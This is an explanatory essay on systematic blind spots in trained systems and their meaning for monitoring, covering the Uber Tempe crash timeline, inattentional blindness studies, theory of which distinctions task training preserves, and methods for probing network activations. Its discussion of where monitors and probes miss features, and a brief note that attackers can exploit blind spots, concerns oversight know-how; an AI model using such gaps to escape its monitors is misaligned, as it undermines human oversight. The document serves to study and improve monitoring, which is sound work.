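# Systematic Blind Spots in Trained AI Systems and What They Mean for Monitoring

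## What a blind spot in a trained system is

A blind spot in a trained system is a class of situations or features that the system consistently misses. A feature is any property of the input or environment that can vary, such as an object's colour or the presence of a warning in a file. A trained system is a program that gets its behaviour from data or experience, such as an image classifier, a game-playing agent or a language model. An automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, often billions of them, to lower or raise a training objective, such as prediction error or reward, until the program does its task well. The objective rewards the system for telling apart situations that call for different answers, but it need not reward telling apart anything else, so a system can score very well while missing some feature of its surroundings.

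Blind spots matter most where people rely on a system to notice things that nobody wrote into its objective. They also matter for monitors, which are the people, programs or models that watch another system's inputs, internals or outputs for signs of trouble. Many monitors are trained systems too, and can have their own blind spots.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's logs, and its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline of what the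 software registered. The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her at 5.2 seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Class the software gave her | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, from here on) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
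| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still and left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane: emergency |

The software sorted every object it detected into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or other. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, the goal was usually to drive along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions. The woman's class changed repeatedly, so the software kept having to predict her path without them. When it did keep her in one class long enough to build up a track, it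 predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. At 1.5 seconds it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

The software never classed her as a pedestrian. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the software also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross only from their observed speed, and only while their label stayed the same. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers.

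Engineers also determined how the car would respond once its software registered the emergency, which happened 1.2 seconds before impact. They worried about false alarms, so they had built in a one-second delay during which the software held back the brakes and did not alert the operator. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if braking at up to 0.71 g (0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity) could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late for that, so with 0.2 seconds left the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its emergency braking on, the car avoided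 the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

The operator, who was the last monitor, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. The NTSB named her failure to watch both the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

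It is hard to say how much of this was due to training. The car's perception software kept switching between classes, which NTSB attributes to the general difficulty of identifying objects. But people wrote the rules that discarded the track, assigned jaywalkers no goal and delayed braking. The Tempe crash is therefore useful for showing where a signal can get lost, but it is weak evidence about what training does by itself.

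### Four places where a signal can be lost

The feature may be lost at the sensor, so that it never reaches the system's input. In Tempe, the radar and lidar detected the woman, but she becomes visible in the forward-camera recordings only about 2 seconds before impact. A system using only those recordings could not have detected her before then, however good its training. The test for this kind of loss is whether any method could distinguish the two situations using the raw input. If none could, the remedy is another sensor or a better one.

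A neural network turns its input into a representation, the pattern of internal activations (numbers) that the input produces. The encoding is the mapping from states of the world to these patterns. If two states get the same representation, the encoding has merged them, and nothing later in the system can separate them. Loss at encoding means that the feature is in the input but nobody can recover it from the representation. Something close to this happened at 5.2 seconds, when a walking woman and an abandoned shopping cart on the same spot could both have been recorded as "other, standing still". The comparison is inexact because that was an entry in a program's model of the road, and a network's activations are seldom so easy to read. Researchers usually test a network with a probe, a small classifier they train on the activations to find out whether it can read the feature from them.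 The remedy is to change the training data, the objective or the design of the network so that training favors keeping the distinction.

A feature can also remain in the representation but fail to affect the output when it should. A probe will not reveal this loss in use, because the probe still finds the feature. Detecting it requires changing the feature, in the input or inside the network, and checking whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the part of the system that turns the representation into an answer needs repair.

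It can be hard to tell whether a system failed to encode information or failed to use it. NTSB's timeline describes the woman's tracking history as "unavailable" after the software changed her classification, but elsewhere NTSB writes that the software "no longer considered" it. If her old positions were no longer in memory, the failure was in encoding, and the repair was to store them. If they were still in memory but the path predictor didn't use them, the failure was in use, and the repair was to connect them to the predictor. Uber's fix covers both possibilities because, since the crash, its software has predicted paths from all of an object's earlier positions, even when the object's classification changes.

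The last kind is loss in report or action, where the system can report or use the feature under another instruction or setting but does not do so in the current task. The Uber software registered an emergency but for one full second neither braked hard nor alerted anyone. It would have braked hard after the delay if that could still have prevented the crash. The test for this kind of loss holds the input fixed and varies the instruction or setting. The repair can be comparatively simple. Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when it would only make a crash less severe, and neither change required a new sensor or a better classifier.

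A team that misidentifies where the loss occurred will fix the wrong thing. Sharper cameras would not have shortened the one-second delay, and removing the delay would have gained only about a second of braking when the software had already wasted four. Uber reran the crash in simulation with its September 2018 software, which classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. But that version included several of the changes at once, so we can't tell from the result how much each one contributed.

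### Errors of other kinds

The word "consistently" in the definition separates a blind spot from a random error. Suppose a detector misses 2 of every 100 pedestrians. If the misses are random, adding a second, independent detector of the same quality reduces the pedestrians missed by both to 4 in 10,000. If the 2 are always people pushing bicycles, and the second detector has the same gap, both still miss 2 in 100. The first detector's average accuracy is 98% in both cases, so that figure cannot distinguish them. None of the rapidly changing labels in Tempe was right, so averaging over them would not have produced "pedestrian", even though the changes look like noise at first.

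Hallucination is the opposite error, in which the system reports something that is not there. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) treats the two errors as complementary, and a system can make both. Measures against one can make the other worse. For example, Uber's one-second delay was meant to prevent responses to nonexistent hazards, but it also delayed the response to a real one.

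An adversarial input is one crafted to make a system fail, typically by changing an image so slightly that a person would hardly notice. The system then reacts strongly to a change that should not matter, whereas a system with a blind spot fails to react to a difference that should. A blind spot can also cause a failure without an adversary, as in Tempe, where the woman was just crossing a road. An attacker who learns of a blind spot can still exploit it.

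### The human comparison

People also miss plainly visible things when they are busy with something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In the best-known experiment, from 1999, Simons and Chabris showed observers a 75-second video of two teams passing basketballs, one in white shirts and one in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. Partway through, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked across the scene for 5 seconds. Of the 192 observers whose data they kept, 46% did not notice her. Because the gorilla was black, observers following the black team noticed it more often (58%) than those following the white team (27%).

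Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, tested the same idea on experts. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in chest scans and inserted a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule into the last case. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not see it. According to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

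The evidence is mixed on whether years of practice made the radiologists more likely to miss the gorilla. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) presents a case in which expertise can increase inattentional blindness, but it also cites earlier work in which skilled basketball players noticed the gorilla in the passing video more often than novices did, and four radiologists but no novices noticed the one in the chest scans. Also, not every missed finding in a hospital is a case of inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults and colleagues, 2024) notes that finding one abnormality can make a radiologist less likely to find the next, which may not be the same phenomenon.

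Researchers also dispute where the human loss occurs. The classic experiments ask people whether they noticed anything unusual and take "no" to mean that they saw nothing. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, added a question about what had appeared. In their first experiment, a red line appeared unexpectedly at one side of the display, and 28.6% of participants denied noticing anything. When asked to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Across five experiments with some 25,000 participants, those who denied noticing anything could, as a group, also report colour and shape better than chance. These group results cannot show what any one person saw, but they suggest that part of inattentional blindness is a loss in reporting, and that people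 had processed more information than their answers implied.

The comparison proves rather little about machines. The observers missed the gorilla because of an instruction they received minutes before, and in similar earlier studies people who watched without a counting task always noticed the unexpected figure. A network that has merged two states keeps them merged whatever instruction it receives. The closer machine counterpart is loss in report or action. Shin has run a version of the gorilla test on language and vision models, but cautions that similar behaviour need not come from a similar mechanism, since transformers (the network design behind most current language models) lack the human bottleneck of limited attention.

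Neither the crash, which involved many hand-written rules, nor the counting experiment, which was done on people, can show whether training for a task causes such losses or whether someone who knows the task could foresee them. A simple reason to expect training to cause them is that it does not favor keeping a distinction that the task never rewards. But a system may keep such a distinction anyway, perhaps because it comes along with something useful, as when people watching black shirts noticed the black gorilla. Predicting a blind spot therefore requires knowing which distinctions a given set of tasks forces a system to keep, and there is a formal theory of this.

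## When selection for a task removes distinctions

The theory comes from a dispute about perception in animals. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and several colleagues have argued that perception tuned to payoff should outcompete perception tuned to the truth, because natural selection acts on the payoff of what an animal does. Many perception researchers assume instead that selection makes perception accurate, since an animal that sees its surroundings as they are should choose better and leave more offspring. Hoffman calls his view the interface theory of perception, comparing perception to a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine although they look nothing like its circuits. He goes as far as doubting that space and time have much basis in reality. The narrower claim, that success at a task does not require a faithful picture of the world, could apply to anything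 an optimisation process shapes, including a neural network.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs die if the water is too salty or too fresh, so egg survival rises with salinity, peaks and then falls. Suppose the frog has only four percepts, or internal labels it can give a pool. A veridical (truthful) system would use them for four successive ranges of salinity. An interface system would use them for four levels of egg survival, so a rather fresh pool and a rather salty one would look identical if the eggs did equally well in both. Confusing the two pools would do the frog no harm if all it did was lay eggs.

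### Games in which accurate perception loses

Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, tested the idea with what they called interface games. In one game that they solved exactly, two agents compete for three territories, each with a random amount of food between 1 and some maximum. An agent with the "truth" strategy perceives the exact amounts. An agent with the "simple" strategy perceives only a colour for each territory, which is green if the amount is above a threshold and red otherwise. If any territories are green, it picks one of them at random. Gathering more information takes time and energy, so the simple agent chooses first, and the game subtracts the extra energy from the truth agent's payoff.

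With a maximum of 100, their formulas give a best threshold of about 58. The simple agent then collects about 70 units of food on average and the truth agent about 55, before energy use is subtracted. The simple agent does better because it chooses first. If the truth agent chose first, it would average about 75. Mark and colleagues present the result as one about information that takes time and energy to obtain.

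The simple agent's percepts still preserve a true order, since every green territory has more food than every red one. Mark and colleagues then added interface strategies, whose percepts need not preserve any such order, and found that these could drive the other strategies to extinction. This requires a payoff that rises and then falls with quantity, as in the frog's pools. If more is always better, a strategy that ranks territories by payoff also ranks them by quantity. The games also assume an infinite population whose members meet at random, and a single rule for calculating a territory's payoff.

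Hoffman's group later replaced the simulations with proofs. Dalla Riva's 2026 preprint *Between Interface and Truth* summarises their "fitness beats truth" theorem. When perceptual capacity is limited, an encoding tuned to fitness will generally beat a faithful one, because the faithful one uses up percepts on differences that don't affect payoff. A companion result is that a single payoff function will usually fail to preserve structure, such as the order of a set of quantities or the cycle of the hours, and the probability that it preserves such structure approaches zero as the number of states grows.

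Suppose 11 amounts of some resource each have a different payoff. The payoffs can be ranked in 39,916,800 ways, and only two of them, steadily rising and steadily falling, keep the amounts in order. This count treats all rankings as equally likely, which is unrealistic because similar amounts usually have similar payoffs. But a smooth curve that rises to a single peak and then falls also breaks the order, so smoothness alone does not ensure a faithful encoding.

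None of this shows that losing information helps by itself. If one encoding keeps every distinction that another makes and adds more, an agent can always ignore the additions. Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues checked this exhaustively in a world of four states in *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. In 135 comparisons between an encoding and a finer version of it, the finer one allowed higher accuracy in 90 and equal accuracy in the other 45. They point out that this follows from a much older theorem.

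An interface strategy can get a higher payoff than the truth strategy only if gathering extra information lowers the truth strategy's payoff, or if both have too few percepts to represent every distinction and the truth strategy uses its percepts on the wrong ones. Dalla Riva makes the related point that with one task and plenty of percepts, both encodings can reach zero error, so selection for that task favors neither.

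### One perceptual system for many goals

Berke and colleagues questioned the assumption that there is only one payoff function. Their frog also has to eat, and the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water. A frog that cannot tell fresh pools from salty ones is good at laying eggs but bad at finding food. Even a single goal may need more than an interface provides. Dalla Riva reports Anderson's (2015) argument that an animal that perceives only how far a resource is from its ideal level cannot tell whether to seek more or less of it.

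Hoffman and Manish Singh had asked in 2012 whether having more goals would bring perception closer to the truth. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open until someone modelled it.

A defender of the interface theory could reply that perception tracks the average payoff across all goals. Berke and colleagues answer that an animal acts on one goal at a time, so a pool's average value for eating and egg-laying is of little use to a hungry frog. The defender could also say that perception changes with the goal, so that the same pool looks different to a hungry frog than to one about to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues answer that human perception does not seem to work that way. People who have just measured the two lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion, and know they are equal, still see one as longer. Psychologists call this insulation from goals and beliefs cognitive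 impenetrability. Many of them dispute that perception has this property, and Berke and colleagues make their argument conditional on it.

Berke and colleagues reused the design of the earlier simulations but varied the number of goals, each represented by a payoff function. The world had 11 amounts of a resource, and each of 1,000 agents had a fixed rule that turned each amount into red or green. In each of 100 rounds, the program picked a payoff function from a pool and offered every agent the same 2 to 11 amounts. Each agent knew which payoff function was in force, worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, and took an item of that colour. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colours in an offspring's rule had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping. Berke and colleagues ran the simulation for 1,500 generations, 1,000 times for each of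 nine pool sizes. They excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall, because veridical perception would have won trivially with those.

A veridical rule ended up as the most common one in 8% of runs with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. This happened even though about 99% of the possible rules, and so of the random starting population, were not veridical.

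The number of goals mattered less than how different they were. In a second set of simulations with only two payoff functions, veridical rules won 10% of runs when the two functions overlapped almost completely, 91% when they overlapped by half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth.

Berke and colleagues used a weak definition of "veridical", which covered any rule that put all the red amounts on one side of a boundary and all the green amounts on the other. With 2,000 payoff functions, 82% of agents ended up with a boundary near the middle, between the fifth and sixth amounts or the sixth and seventh. Such an agent gets the order right but cannot tell 1 from 5. The simulations support the claim that varied goals push a fixed encoding toward the world's structure, but not the claim that the encoding then keeps most of the information about the world.

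The result also depends on similar amounts having similar payoffs. If payoffs varied at random from one amount to the next, Berke and colleagues would expect no particular rule to win. They also say that a perceptual system with more dimensions than tasks could devote each dimension to one task and remain an interface. They concede that the interface theory may fit an animal with very few goals, such as the dung beetle.

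### The separation condition

Berke and colleagues had simulations but no proof. Dalla Riva supplies one, and with it a rule for which distinctions an encoding needs.

His world has a finite number of states, and each state w has a probability P(w) greater than zero. An encoding gives each state one of M percepts, merging states with the same percept into a cell. A task f assigns each state a number that is the right answer in that state, such as 1 if a predator is present and 0 if not. The task distribution gives each task a weight, larger for tasks that come up often or have high stakes. The encoding has to stay the same across tasks, but the system may use a different readout (the rule for getting from percepts to answers) for each task.

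Suppose the system must estimate the answer from a percept and is penalized by the square of its error. Its best estimate is the average of the right answers over the states in that percept's cell, weighted by their probabilities. The remaining error is the variance of the answer within the cell. Averaging this over all cells and all tasks gives the Bayes risk of the encoding, the lowest error any readout could achieve with it.

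To find out which merges cause the risk, Dalla Riva defines a distance between two states:

D(w₁, w₂) = E[(f(w₁) − f(w₂))²]

E is the weighted average over tasks, and D is the average squared difference between the right answers in the two states. D is zero if both states have the same right answer on every task, except perhaps tasks with no weight. The separation condition is that D is above zero, which means the tasks separate the two states.

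The variance of a set of numbers depends only on the squared differences between pairs of them, so the risk breaks up into one term for each merged pair:

risk = sum over merged pairs of P(w₁) × P(w₂) × D(w₁, w₂) / P(cell)

No term in the risk can be negative, so a harmless merge cannot offset a harmful one. The risk is therefore zero exactly when every merged pair has D = 0. Zero risk also requires at least one percept for each group of states that the tasks do not separate from one another.

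If there are fewer percepts than that, the encoding has to merge some separated states. The best encoding sorts the states into M cells so that the sum is as low as possible, which Dalla Riva compares to methods that sort data points into a fixed number of clusters. Whether a distinction survives then depends on how much is lost by dropping it rather than another. This explains why the boundary fell near the middle in Berke's simulations. With 11 amounts and two colours, no encoding could keep all the amounts distinct, and an even split was roughly the best sorting.

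Adding a task can require an encoding to distinguish more pairs of states, but it does not remove any existing requirement as long as the old tasks keep some weight. The number of tasks is still a poor guide to how much the encoding has to keep. A single task is enough to require it to distinguish every state if the right answer is different in each one, whereas even a hundred tasks do not require it to distinguish states that differ only in a feature all those tasks ignore.

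When a task does not separate two states, an encoding can merge them or keep them apart without adding to the risk. If there are enough percepts, the distinction may therefore disappear, but nothing forces it to. If percepts are scarce, keeping this useless distinction may mean losing a useful one. A penalty on information also favors merging. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues subtract such a penalty from accuracy, so a finer encoding that is no more accurate scores worse whenever the penalty is above zero. Even a more accurate encoding can score worse if the penalty is large enough. In one of their examples, telling one of the four states from the rest raises accuracy from 50% to 75% and takes 0.81 bits of information, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is less than about 31 percentage points of accuracy per bit.

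### Four states and two tasks

Suppose an animal faces four equally likely situations, in which food is either present or absent and a predator is either present or absent. The animal has two yes/no tasks: judging whether there is food, with weight 1 − q, and judging whether there is a predator, with weight q.

Two situations that differ only in the predator are at distance q, because only the predator task gives them different answers. Two that differ only in food are at distance 1 − q, and two that differ in both are at distance 1. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the tasks separate all four situations.

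With two percepts, the animal could encode only food. Each cell then contains one situation with a predator and one without, so the best estimate on the predator task is always 1/2, with a squared error of 1/4. The food task has no error, so the total risk is q/4. If the animal encodes only predators, the risk is (1 − q)/4 by the same reasoning.

| Percepts | What the encoding tells apart | Risk | Risk if q = 0.05 |
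|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Food from no food | q/4 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | Predator from no predator | (1 − q)/4 | 0.2375 |
| 2 | One situation from the other three | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| 3 | Food from no food, and predators only where there is food | q/8 | 0.00625 |
| 4 | All four situations | 0 | 0 |

With two percepts, the best encoding always captures just one of the two features, the one needed for the task with the higher weight. At q = 0.05 the animal encodes food and cannot detect predators, yet its risk is only a twentieth of what it would be with no perception.

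A third percept halves the remaining risk. The animal can then detect predators either only where there is food or only where there is none, and the two arrangements are equally good. If it detects them only where there is food, someone who tested it only at feeding places might conclude that it detects predators perfectly well. With four percepts, the risk is zero and the encoding preserves both features for any q above zero. If q is zero, encoding food alone is already perfect, so an animal with four percepts may keep or drop the predator distinction, while an animal with two has to drop it.

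The best encoding depends on the scale of each task's answers as well as on the tasks' weights. If missing a predator matters more, so that the right answer on the predator task is 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1, the squared differences on that task grow a hundredfold. At q = 0.05, encoding only food would then have a risk of 1.25, and encoding only predators would be better.

How often each situation occurs also matters. Suppose predators are present in only 1% of cases, whether or not there is food, and the answers are again 0 and 1. Encoding food alone now has a risk of only about 0.01 × q, because the animal is nearly always right to assume there is no predator. With two percepts, it will encode food until the predator task has about 96% of the weight. A system can therefore face the predator task constantly and still gain little by encoding predators, if they are rarely present.

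The example can be checked against the work of Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, whose world also has four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Two of their three tasks are to identify the first digit and to identify the second, which have the same form as the food and predator tasks. They list all 15 possible encodings, with the best accuracy each allows. An encoding of the first digit alone retains one bit of information and allows perfect accuracy on the first-digit task. An encoding with three percepts that merges 00 with 10 retains 1.5 bits but allows at most 75% accuracy on that task. When they compared every pair of different encodings on seven tasks and mixtures of tasks, the encoding with less information allowed higher accuracy in 60 comparisons and lower accuracy in 296. The amount of information in a representation is therefore some guide to how useful it is, but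 a poor guide to whether it contains a particular feature.

Their results match the ranking in the table except at one point, because they score answers as right or wrong instead of by squared error. When both tasks have equal weight, an encoding that tells one situation from the other three does as well under their scoring as an encoding of one feature, with both averaging 75% correct. Under squared error, the first encoding does worse, with a risk of 1/6 against 1/8. The choice of penalty can therefore affect which distinctions survive when percepts are scarce.

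### From the theory to neural networks

Dalla Riva argues that his results about the best encoding hold whatever process finds it, whether natural selection or gradient descent (the usual way to train a neural network). He reports no experiments on networks. How far the results apply to networks depends on how well networks fit the assumptions behind them.

The fit is good when a network processes its input the same way for every task. Many vision-language models, for example, first encode an image without access to the user's question, so two images merged at that stage stay merged whatever the user asks. In a language model, however, the instruction is part of the input, and the model can encode the same document differently after different instructions. It may therefore merge two documents under one instruction and distinguish them under another, unless the merge happens before the instruction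 has any influence. Dalla Riva allows for partial adjustment of this kind and expects it to make the encoding coarser. If the encoding adapts fully to each task, Hoffman's single-task argument applies to every task separately.

The theory also assumes that a network has the best possible readout for each task, which may not be true. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues took an encoding that keeps all four states apart, chose the best readout for one task and applied it unchanged to another. It fell short in all six combinations of tasks. An encoding that satisfies the separation condition therefore keeps the information a task needs, but a network may still fail to use it.

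Squared error is the least troublesome assumption. The result about zero risk holds for any penalty that is lowest only when the system gives the true probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers and language models, is one such penalty. In the four-state example, it gives a risk of q bits for encoding food alone and 1 − q bits for encoding predators alone, so the encoding with lower risk still leaves out the distinction needed for the task with less weight. Reward is different because it depends only on what an agent does. An agent trained on reward may need only the distinctions that affect the value of its actions, an idea researchers call value equivalence.

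Training may also stop short of the best encoding, as Dalla Riva's simulations show. He gave populations of 500 agents a world of 11 states and 11 percepts, enough for each state to have its own percept, and let them evolve for 5,000 generations under six families of tasks. The tasks in every family distinguished between all the states, so only an encoding that did the same could reach zero risk. In the family where every pair of states was far apart, about 63% of agents ended up with such an encoding. The share was about 17% in the next family and close to zero in the other four.

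Average risk was low in all six and, if anything, lowest where the fewest agents had kept every distinction. Merging two states a tiny distance apart does so little harm that selection could not remove the merge faster than mutation brought it back. Gradient descent has no mutation, but it also gets only a weak signal to keep a distinction that barely affects the objective, so something similar probably happens in networks. A low average error is therefore weak evidence that a network has kept a rarely needed distinction.

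Training can also miss the theory's optimum by keeping distinctions that no task rewards. A network with random weights already passes on much of its input, and the separation condition does not imply that training will remove the information that no task needs. Experiments on networks are needed to measure how much of it training suppresses.

The theory also assumes that every state has a positive probability, but real training data leave out many situations. If a pair of situations never occurs in training, failing to distinguish them adds nothing to the training error, even if the difference is vital once the system is in use. The theory also takes the states and tasks as given. Dalla Riva considers the objection that this makes it circular and replies that whether two states are separated is a fact about the tasks, which someone has to measure. The reply is fair, but nobody can list all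 the states and tasks of a large language model, so the condition is more practical as a design check on a short list of features that someone already worries about.

Capacity is the hardest assumption to apply to real networks. The theory counts percepts, but a network's activations are continuous numbers, and even a small layer has far more possible patterns than any training set has examples, so by that count a network would hardly ever run out of patterns. Its real limits are probably softer, such as the precision of the numbers, the width of its layers, any penalty on large weights and the length of training. Because activations are continuous, exact merging is also likely to be rare. Two different inputs will usually produce at least slightly different activations, but the difference may be too small or too tangled for the later layers to use. For a real network, then, the question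 is usually how easily the difference can be recovered rather than whether the inputs are merged, and the answer depends on the method researchers use to look for it.

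## How to test whether a network represents a feature

If a probe trained on a network's activations can predict a feature on new examples, the activations contain that feature in some form. If the probe fails, the feature may be missing, the probe may be the wrong kind, or the test may be too small to tell.

### Training a probe

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect abstract concepts, including ambition, in language models. They defined ambition, then had a language model write pairs of short passages with the same sentence structure, one showing ambition and the other not. A prompted model then labelled every passage, and they kept only the pairs with opposite labels, so that a probe could not predict the label from sentence structure. This left 11,854 passages.

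Abdelwahab and colleagues fed each passage into the model under study and recorded its activations at every layer, either at the last token (a word or piece of a word) or averaged over all tokens. In Llama-3-8B this gives 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and predicts that the concept is present if the total is above a threshold. Training adjusts only the probe, not the language model. They used 70% of the examples for training and 10% for validation, and measured accuracy on the remaining 20%.

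### What to compare the accuracy with

The lowest baseline is chance. If 90% of files contain no warning, a probe that always predicts "no warning" gets 90% right, so researchers often balance the classes to make chance 50%.

A network of the same design with random weights is a harder baseline, because probes can score highly even on random features, as Chun, Polo and Chung note in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026). If the trained network scores no better than the untrained one, training did not make the feature easier to read, though the feature is still there. If it scores clearly worse, training made the feature harder to read.

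A probe can also get answers right by memorising. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that labels "walk" a verb by recognising the word, without using anything the network stores about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

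"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their order by accuracy. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to recognise each word.

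Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell sharply when the network had random weights. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the random task may be rather trivial and unlike natural language, and offers a different baseline. The choice between the two may not matter much, since *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that they have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy.

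Control tasks also need items that recur. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as assigning random labels to inputs. But if the inputs are whole passages that each appear once, no probe can predict the random label of a new passage better than chance. Control accuracy is then the same for every probe, so selectivity adds no information beyond ordinary accuracy.

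### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much a given kind of predictor can recover about a feature. Let X be the representation, Y the feature, and V the set of predictors that someone is able to use, such as all linear probes. The usable information is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach without the representation, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest it can reach with it. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the right answer. If a feature is present half the time, the best prediction without the representation is 50%, which gives an average penalty of 1 bit. If the representation lowers the average penalty to 0.3 bits, the usable information is the difference, 0.7 bits.

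Suppose a layer has two independent activations, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the feature is present exactly when they are equal. The best linear probe under log loss predicts 50% for every input, so linear probes have zero usable information about the feature. A probe with a small hidden layer can check whether the two activations match, which gives it the full one bit. Both results are correct because usable information is defined relative to V, the set of allowed probes.

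Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message, which contains everything in the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Standard information theory treats the encrypted message and the plain text as equivalent because it puts no limit on the reader's computation. In that theory, processing can never add information. Usable information, however, can increase with processing, for example when a network turns pixels into activations that a linear probe can read.

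A test can show that a network is blind to a feature only if V, the set of readouts considered, includes every readout that the rest of the network could compute. That set is far larger than the set of linear probes. Testing a larger V also generally requires more data, because the error bound that Xu and colleagues derive grows with the complexity of V. The designer of a monitor has an easier problem, because V only needs to include the readouts that the monitor will run.

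### Decodable, used or missing

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The feature can be decoded | A probe beats chance on new examples, with good selectivity where items recur | The labels go along with something else that the probe reads |
| The network uses the feature | Removing or changing it in the activations changes the output, and an equally large random change does not | The intervention damages other features too |
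| The network lacks the feature | Probes fail at every layer and position that matters, on enough examples, and changing the feature in the input leaves the output as it was | The test is too small, or the probe reads the wrong place |

Only an intervention can show that the network uses the feature. The simplest one removes the probe's direction from the activations. If h is the vector of activations and w is the probe's weights scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces h with h − (w · h)w and runs the rest of the network. The old probe now gives every input the same score, but the activations may still encode the feature in another way, so the researcher has to train new probes on the edited activations. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, note that such erasure methods assume the information occupies a linear subspace, and that earlier work found that debiasing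 could hide information rather than remove it. An unchanged output therefore counts as evidence against use only if the new probes also fail.

Researchers can also change a feature instead of removing it. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs and copy activations from one run into the other. In steering, they add a concept's direction to the activations and check whether the output contains more of the concept. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 17 concepts in three language models and found that good detection often did not lead to good steering. For most concepts, steering changed the share of concept words in the generated text by less than 0.05 on average. This does not prove that the models ignore those concepts, because the direction that best separates two sets of passages may not be the one that later layers use.

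Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found a sharper split between what a probe reads and what determines the next token. They replaced parts of two small language models with approximations built from sparse features, each active on only some inputs, and traced which features drove a toxicity probe's score and which drove the next token. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Switching off those that mattered only to the next token changed that token on every prompt and left the average score at 101.8. The split was less clean for truthfulness, where switching off the probe's features changed the next token on 25% of prompts.

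Part of this contrast arises because Palit and colleagues excluded from the probe-only set every feature they had traced to the next token. The most likely next token can also stay the same while its probability or the text after it changes. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a successful probe as evidence that the feature affects what the model does next.

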